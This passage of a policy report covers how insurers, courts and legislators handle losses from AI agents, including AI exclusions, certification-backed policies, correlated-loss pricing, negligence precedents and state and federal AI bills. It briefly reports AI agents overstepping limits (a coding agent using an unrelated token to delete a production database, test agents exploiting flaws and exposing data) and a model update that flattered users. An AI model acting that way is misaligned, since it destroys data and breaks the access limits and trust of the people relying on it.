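Insurers cover AI agents mostly through silent coverage, in policies they wrote for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or injuries to the public. Trout and colleagues report that silent coverage made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. They also report that many insurers have no data on their exposure, so that number must be rough.

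### The exclusions of January 2026

Most American insurers base their general liability policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages their property or harms them in certain other ways, such as by defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that the office introduced in January 2026.

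| Form | What it removes from cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the firm's products and completed work |

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. That definition includes agents as well as programs that only write text. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes about how far the exclusions reach. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to check a ladder's design, and the ladder later collapses and injures someone. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, and the manufacturer could reply that it arose out of the engineer's mistake.

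W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. If each record is one insurer's filing in one state, that equals about 48 insurers filing in all 49 states.

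A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may hold back because a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, told Hinton that many firms had lost cover without knowing it. That is plausible, but the filings don't record which policies contain the exclusion, so they can't be used to count those firms.

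The three standard forms would have made little difference to claims from the coding accidents of 2025 and 2026. General liability policies usually don't treat electronic data as property, so PocketOS probably could not have claimed for its database even without the forms. The forms matter more for an agent that controls machinery or publishes false statements about a competitor. Kenneally also found exclusions spreading in cyber policies and in policies for technology firms' professional mistakes, the two kinds a firm like PocketOS would turn to.

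A firm that loses cover this way may struggle to replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one that a state has licensed the insurer to sell, fills the gap. In Britain, by contrast, some insurers are writing AI explicitly into their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

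### ElevenLabs and the policies that name AI

Insurers offer affirmative cover for AI either as an addition to an existing policy, often with its own lower limit, or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues report that separate policies cover losses such as invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to reputation, with limits up to $50 million. The largest companies would need limits ten to a hundred times as high. Trout and colleagues describe the policies as expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow.

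The best-known example is the policy announced on February 11 by ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices. Businesses have used its platform to build more than three million voice agents for work such as customer support and scheduling. The company obtained the policy by earning an AIUC-1 certificate, for which its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The testers modelled their scenarios on real failures, including invented answers and malicious instructions.

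The policy covers financial loss from invented answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive. ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something incorrect. Neither account mentions deleted data or mistaken payments, so the policy may not cover the kind of accident PocketOS had.

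Established insurers back the policy, but ElevenLabs identifies them only as "leading insurers" and has not published the limit, price or deductible. Without these terms, an outsider can't tell whether the insurers are confident in the tests or have agreed to risk only a small sum. A $50 million limit with a low deductible would be strong evidence of confidence, while a $500,000 limit would be very weak evidence. AIUC's share of the losses is also unknown.

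The tests average only about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed every test in a category, their true failure rate there could still be as high as 0.7 percent, or one conversation in 140, at 95 percent confidence. An insurer therefore needs a low coverage limit or other evidence before it can set a price.

ElevenLabs says that building an agent on its platform takes a customer up to 75 percent of the way to a certificate. The customer has to do the rest, and one whose agent answers questions about property finished in four weeks. A customer's insurer would still want to know what the agent was connected to.

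### Losses without an intruder

The intrusions by agents under test in the summer of 2026 led cyber insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, to review their policies. Most were clarifying how the existing language applied to AI rather than excluding it, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a late-August Reuters report in Claims Journal based on interviews with analysts and eight executives at major companies. QBE said its policies would still cover losses from a conventional cyber incident caused by an AI-related event. Beazley said it was developing new cover.

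Most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a particular security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack taking down a server. An agent can do the same damage with access that its owner deliberately gave it. The Reuters report describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. With no conventional hacker involved, the agent exploits one of those flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data.

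A payment can go wrong even more simply. Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, which sells identity checks for agents, gives an example in *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026). An agent with permission to make payments of up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to pay. Nobody stole a password or exceeded a limit, so a cyber insurer could say there was no security event, and a crime insurer could say there was no crime.

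PocketOS would be a harder case. Its agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task, which the company could call unauthorised access. An insurer could answer that the token was valid and the agent was the company's own. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, so under one of those PocketOS would not need to show unauthorised access. The intruder at Hugging Face came from outside, but an insurer might still dispute whether software counts as an attacker if the policy's wording assumes a person.

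Some executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event. This second exclusion would leave the customer in Fayyaz's example without cover.

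Brokers and insurers had not resolved these questions by December. In September the insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, did not name them. A customer with four insurers could therefore find each one saying that another should pay.

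John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has reason to prefer broad policies. But a related firm, Marsh Risk, makes the sound practical point that as AI becomes part of ordinary work, nobody will be able to separate its contribution to a loss from the other causes.

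### Whether precautions change the price

Insurers shape how firms deploy agents only if a firm that lacks a precaution pays more or can't get cover. By late 2026 insurers had started asking firms about their rules for using AI, their inventories of AI systems and their procedures for assessing those systems' risks, according to Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora (Hinton, 2026, *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*). Sahlberg does not say that the answers affect the premium.

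Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, quotes Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for insurance advisers. Leledakis has seen insurers look for access controls, human review of AI-assisted messages, and logs of AI outputs, but he could not confirm that they treated the management of AI as a standard or decisive criterion. In November the broker Lockton warned that transactions by agents could lead to different underwriting and pricing, according to Snape (2026) in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*.

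AIUC's scheme comes closest to a real requirement, because a firm must earn the certificate to get the insurance that depends on it. But the certificate leaves some of the most useful precautions optional, including human approval of sensitive actions. Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for agents with stronger safeguards, but their examples of actual discounts come from cyber insurance (up to 25 percent for good security) and insurance for nuclear plants (up to about 40 percent). Their co-authors include employees of QBE and the broker Aon, who would have been well placed to supply an example for agents.

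No insurer appears to have said publicly that it refuses cover or changes its price depending on whether a firm has a specific precaution, such as restricted tokens or independent backups. Some may set such terms in private negotiations with large clients. But a precaution spreads through insurance partly because other firms hear that they will need it, as they did with multi-factor authentication after the ransomware losses.

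Firms may also give unreliable answers to insurers' questions. RSA, which sells identity security, sponsored a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at large organisations. Among those who were extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49 percent reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17 percent of the least confident. RSA suggests that the confident firms may have improved their controls after an incident, or may have been more confident than their controls justified (Hinton, 2026, *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*).

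The confident firms may also notice more incidents, or run more agents. The survey can't separate these explanations, but under any of them an underwriter would be wrong to give a discount for confidence. RSA's chief executive advises underwriters to ask for evidence instead of ratings. For a coding agent, this evidence could be a list of the credentials it can reach and what each one allows it to do.

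Insurers' older security questions are little help in assessing AI agents. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that in 329 of them, or 92 percent, no standard cyber precaution would have made a useful difference. Multi-factor authentication, for example, verifies who is logging in but doesn't check whether an agent's decision is sensible. The exact share is less reliable than the general point, because the sample covers many kinds of AI incidents and Kenneally's company would benefit if insurers wanted new evidence.

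### When many clients lose money at once

An insurer also has to consider whether its clients' agents could fail together. Suppose it has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. It should expect to pay 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies from year to year, is

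$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

Now suppose that all the clients depend on one system, and its failure would hit every one of them. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the standard deviation is

$1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99.5 million.

The difference affects the price because an insurer must have enough money available for a bad year. With independent losses, $20 million would be enough in more than 99.8 percent of years. If investors want 5 percent a year for keeping that money available, the insurer's cost is $1 million a year, or $1,000 per client on top of the $10,000 for expected losses. Keeping $1 billion available for the billion-dollar year would instead add $50,000 per client. The premium rises from about $11,000 to about $60,000, although no client is more likely to have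 a loss.

Real clients fall between these extremes, but even a little dependence has a large effect. Suppose the clients are divided equally among three model providers, and only a tenth of each client's risk comes from a failure at its provider. The standard deviation is then about $18 million, nearly six times the figure for independent losses.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80 percent of the enterprise market for access to models, according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies supply about 60 percent of the computing services that agents run on. A fault at one provider can quickly reach many customers. In 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

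Market share somewhat overstates the danger. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps in an outage, when a firm knows it has to switch, but much less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. So far researchers have found most of the known shared weaknesses before anyone exploited them on a large scale. Trout and colleagues consider the present risk low or manageable.

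One proposal is for insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now. This protects the insurer but leaves the client without cover for a fault it can do little to prevent. Someone must also determine whether an invented answer came from the model or from the way the client set up the agent. An investigator could run the same prompt on the model alone, but the model may answer differently the second time, so the exclusion would be hard to apply without detailed logs.

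A single error at one client can also cause many losses. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. The insurance policy must specify whether these count as one loss or many. Suppose an agent invents a refund policy that costs 1,000 customers $500 each, and the deployer must pay the first $10,000 of any loss. The insurer pays $490,000 if these count as one loss, but nothing if they count as 1,000 separate losses, because each is below $10,000.

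### The case for pooled data and testing

Insurers usually enter a new market with low limits and offer more as claims teach them about the risk. Trout and colleagues argue that this will be too slow for agents, because claims against last year's agents may be a poor guide to this year's. They want insurers to test each agent as it is now and use the results in the price. Their formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin),

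where exposure is the amount of use, and the system, sector and shared-risk factors raise or lower the price.

Suppose tests suggest that a bank's agent makes a costly error once in 100,000 conversations, that each error costs $2,000, and that the agent has five million conversations a year. The expected annual loss is 50 × $2,000, or $100,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 1.5 for banking and by a shared-risk factor of 1.3, then sets its profit margin at 20 percent of the premium, the premium is about $244,000. A system factor of 0.8 for strong safeguards would reduce it to $195,000. The bank would then have a reason to adopt safeguards that earned the discount and cost less than $49,000 a year.

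The plan also depends on insurers sharing records of incidents, near misses and claims. Trout and colleagues think this should be easier than it was for cyberattacks, because data about agents goes out of date within months, so an insurer gains less by keeping it secret, and because an agent's rate of invented answers is little use to a hacker. In its comments to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed common categories for the records, including the source of the failure and the precaution that limited the loss. With these categories, an insurer could count how often a restricted token had prevented a deletion.

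Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can price a new technology with little data. Insurers estimated the chance of a serious accident at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period put it at one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate roughly right. But the insurers' engineers inspected a small number of plants, and a reactor changes much less from month to month than an agent does.

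Trout's employer, AIUC, would gain business if insurers relied on certificates and regular tests. Some of the evidence for the plan is also weaker than it looks. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of large cyber insurers paid out 29 percent of premiums on average, well below the market, and attribute this partly to careful selection and security advice. But they ranked the insurers by that share, so the best quarter would have had a low average even if the differences were due to luck. Evidence that the same insurers did well year after year would be more convincing.

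The lack of claims is a more immediate problem. Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date" in October, so even pooled claims would be few. Tests can partly fill the gap for frequent errors, but they are less help with rare ones. If the bank's agent makes a costly error once in 20,000 conversations instead of once in 100,000, the right premium is five times as high. The agent may also be given a new model or new permissions before the policy ends. Trout and colleagues propose repeating the tests and monitoring use throughout the year, which would cost more and require access that some clients may refuse.

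Insurers cannot learn from pooled claims or tests of single agents how often a rare failure will hit thousands of firms at once. Trout and colleagues accept that private insurers will offer virtually no cover for disasters above about $50 billion. They suggest covering these through a mutual insurer owned by the model developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Their plan is therefore most convincing for common, limited losses such as wrong refunds, because insurers can count these and deployers can reduce them.

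They nevertheless think that a large company could combine policies from several insurers to buy billions of dollars of cover for its agents by 2030. If all those policies exclude failures of the underlying model, buying more of them will not insure the company against those failures.

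## How courts, statutes and regulators could make an agent standard binding

Court judgments and statutes bind even firms that choose to go without insurance. The newest AI statutes mostly apply to the companies that develop the largest models. A company that deploys an agent is still subject mainly to older law, especially negligence and contract, which judges can apply before anyone has agreed on a standard.

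### Negligence and the custom of a trade

A deployer accused of carelessness may answer that it did what others in its business do. An American case about tugboats limits that defence. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Learned Hand, the judge who devised the Hand formula, wrote the appeal court's opinion, *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). The barges had leaked and their pumps had failed, but Hand found the tugs at fault too, because they had no working radio receivers and their masters missed forecasts of worsening weather. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, at least partly because of such a forecast.

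Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could fairly say that the trade did not expect them. Hand replied, in the opinion Whitney reprints for an economics class in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must decide what the law requires. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. Hand did not need so strong a rule to decide the case, because some tugs carried radios and the court only had to side with the more careful owners. He also noted that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable.

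Restricted tokens and independent backups are like those radios: some firms use them, they cost little, and they work. A deployer whose agent erased a customer's records could not escape liability just by showing that other firms also leave unrestricted tokens in ordinary files. It would have a better defense if its agent had invented a fact, since nobody sells a product that reliably prevents this.

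A written standard can help either side in a lawsuit. AIUC-1 requires limits on an agent's access, so an injured customer could cite it as evidence that people in the field consider such limits necessary. But AIUC-1 doesn't require backups, so a certified deployer might argue that nobody expected it to keep any. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a court could reject that argument.

The Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent, comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that had broken loose. Suppose a deployer could keep an independent backup for $2,000 a year, and without one there is a 1 percent chance each year that its agent will cause its customers a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is

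0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000,

which is more than $2,000. If the backup would prevent the whole loss, a deployer that goes without it is negligent by this test. The backup would still be worth its cost if it prevented only 40 percent of the loss. One that the agent could delete along with the original would prevent almost none of it, so paying for it would be poor evidence of care.

If the chance of a loss were 0.3 percent, the expected loss would be only $1,500 and the deployer could reasonably skip the backup. The answer depends on how often agents delete live data, which nobody has measured. A court would probably rely on expert witnesses and what similar firms do.

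Negligence law has other weaknesses as a way to enforce an agent standard. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so business customers are left to rely on their contracts, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier pays. Courts are also slow. More than four years passed between the storm and Hand's opinion, and an agent that caused a loss would probably have gone through several models before an appeal court ruled on the case.

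### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is about a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out such requests after the journey. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

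Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it made no difference whether the mistake was on an ordinary page or came from a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

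Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision. The ruling also gives deployers little guidance on how much care would be enough, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. An airline that could show it regularly tested for invented answers and promptly corrected any it found could at least have argued that it took enough care. The principle should apply even more clearly to agents. If a company is responsible for a refund policy that its software invents, it will have trouble denying responsibility for a refund that its agent actually pays or a booking that its agent cancels.

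The software's supplier may also have to defend itself. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that job applicants could sue the maker of hiring software directly, on the theory that employers had delegated screening to it. In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a nationwide group. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, and the case is about employment law rather than negligence. But a supplier facing such claims has its own reason to want a standard it can cite in its defense.

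### The European Union's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives private standards a more definite legal effect than American negligence law does. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge a person's creditworthiness. The *provider*, which develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and protect the system against attack.

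Article 40 links these duties to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard stays voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way. By contrast, when an American city adopts the electrical code, the code's text becomes law there.

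The standards were late. The Commission had originally asked for them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Because the standards were not ready, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as machinery. The EU had passed its law before companies had a standard to follow, whereas the law on hair dryers came after most makers already complied with a standard.

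The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would apply to a bank whose agent assesses loan applicants, but usually not to a firm whose coding agent can delete its production database, because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose rather than permissions. The presumption in Article 40 helps providers rather than deployers, who can still give a compliant agent too much access.

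The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Following a voluntary standard is not a defence in itself.

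Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can claim for death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. If a defective agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could sue the agent's maker for the cost of restoring them. PocketOS and its car rental customers, as businesses, could not have claimed for their lost bookings. The directive therefore gives makers of consumer agents a strong reason to prevent deletions, but does little about the business losses in the best-documented accidents.

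### Which incidents companies must report

The AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require reports of serious incidents. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a second New York law on AI developers' transparency and safety, which amended RAISE and brought it closer to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems, with deployers alerting them and the authorities | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
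| What triggers a report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Chiefly death or injury from loss of control or stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
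| What others can learn | National authorities inform the Commission, with no general duty to publish | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report by a state office |

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, an amount of computing that only a few companies can afford. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

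Probably none of the three laws would have required a report on PocketOS. The two state laws apply to Anthropic, which developed the model, and not to PocketOS, Cursor or Railway. Nobody was killed or injured, and the deletion fell far short of a catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Under the AI Act, software for booking rental cars is not a high-risk system. Even if it were, the loss of a database that Railway recovered within days might not count as serious harm to property.

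Data protection law comes closer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that accidentally loses personal data must tell its regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A European company in PocketOS's position might have had to report its missing bookings. But that report would go to a privacy regulator, and the rule does not specifically require the company to describe the agent's permissions or the missing precaution. Most American breach notification laws apply when someone obtains data without permission, so they would not cover a deletion.

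Governments may get warning of a disaster through these laws, but they won't get a record of ordinary failures comparable to Hartford's counts of boiler defects. Trout and colleagues propose to fill part of the gap with a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on NASA's system for collecting reports of aviation safety problems. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. Trout and colleagues also want compulsory reports of severe incidents, similar to those that US rules require from listed companies after major cyberattacks.

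A voluntary database would be the better source on ordinary deletions if firms had a reason to report to it. Pilots can gain some protection from penalties by reporting promptly. A deployer would need similar protection if its report could be used as evidence in a customer's lawsuit, and so would its cloud company.

### Private verifiers and legal protection

Some American states have considered rewarding companies whose AI systems pass an assessment by an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that the state approves. In the strongest version, certification creates a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, which means a court assumes that the company was careful unless the injured person produces enough evidence that it was not. Ohio's cybersecurity law protects companies more, because proof of compliance defeats a claim of carelessness outright.

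Such a presumption could have changed the result in Moffatt's case. The tribunal treated the chatbot's wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it as enough evidence of carelessness. If the chatbot had been certified, Moffatt might have needed evidence of how Air Canada built and tested it. A claimant without a lawyer would have struggled to get that evidence for a claim of $880.

California's SB 813 began by linking certification to protection from liability, but gradually abandoned the idea. The first version, introduced in February 2025, included a presumption in civil cases for certified models, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes it as offering some protection from liability in return for certification to a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety. The bill stalled that year. In the January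 2026 version, verifiers would have certified the "heightened care" of developers and deployers, according to the California Legislature's analysis. By the summer, the bill instead proposed a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. Technology trade associations opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither a commission nor a presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to treat certificates in much the same way even without the law, so a company gains little legal protection from volunteering for an audit.

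The scheme will also take time to start. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. Applicants will propose their own tests and methods. The agency must form working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, much as the electrical conference of 1896 brought rival interests together. These groups will help identify suitable standards, but the law doesn't require them to produce a single code.

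Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes the governor citing concerns raised by "recent incidents". On November 18 he released a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws. Fathom (2026) welcomed the plan and said it reflected many of the group's recommendations, but Fathom sponsored SB 813 and has an interest in presenting the plan as a success.

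Other states have been cautious too. Fathom (2026) reported in April that Virginia had ordered a study of verifiers, and later announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. Ohio considered going further. Citizen Portal reports that a witness at a hearing there described a draft provision for a rebuttable presumption and compared verifiers to Underwriters Laboratories. She expected schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to prefer verified products. If she is right, buyers' preferences could spread the use of a verifier's mark even where it has little effect in court.

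One objection to the presumption is that companies would capture the verifiers, which depend on them for business. California lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. It also requires the agency to have a procedure for suspending a verifier with a conflict of interest. These rules address bribery better than they address Zeltser's fear about AIUC-1, that auditors would compete by offering easy audits. Under a presumption, a lenient verifier would weaken an injured person's claim as well as mislead buyers.

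The other objection is that the state might lock in the wrong rules too early. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it was not obvious which standards would work, and that people should first try out a testing system and gather evidence. The company has since moved a long way, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

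Amodei's argument was about catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it does not resolve the objection for ordinary deployers. Nobody has yet shown that certified agents cause fewer losses. Until someone does, California's rule is more sensible, because a judge can give weight to a good audit and ignore a poor one. A presumption would be easier to justify for a few precautions that an inspector can verify, such as a backup that the agent has no permission to delete.

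### Compulsory audits and the federal override

Illinois has gone further than California, but only for developers. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, as the first state AI law to make companies hire independent auditors. Most of its provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

Congress might override (*preempt*) such state laws before they have much effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Attempts at preemption in 2026 have therefore offered federal rules in exchange.

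On June 2, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the same subject, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

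Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed verifier with access to unredacted records, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. METR's work at Anthropic lacks the force that California's boiler inspections had, and the bill would give that force to an outside check.

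Verifiers would apply a much less exact test than a boiler inspector does. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The sponsors also included an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry, perhaps to guard against capture.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations, including audits and incident reports, on developers over catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. If the bill passed, states could still regulate how companies use and deploy AI, and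 general laws such as negligence would still apply. A state could therefore still adopt a standard for deployed agents.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators on a Senate draft wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. A federal duty of care would give courts a reason to consult standards, but how much it helped deployers' customers would depend on whether it covered deployers and whether injured people could sue under it.

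Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

These bills would let states have rules for deployers, but states have not always wanted to keep such rules. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. It also offered a defence to firms that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO 42001, which gave those voluntary documents a place in state law. After two years of criticism and delay, the legislature rewrote the law in 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the new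 version dropped the duty of care and the governance requirements before the original law had taken effect.
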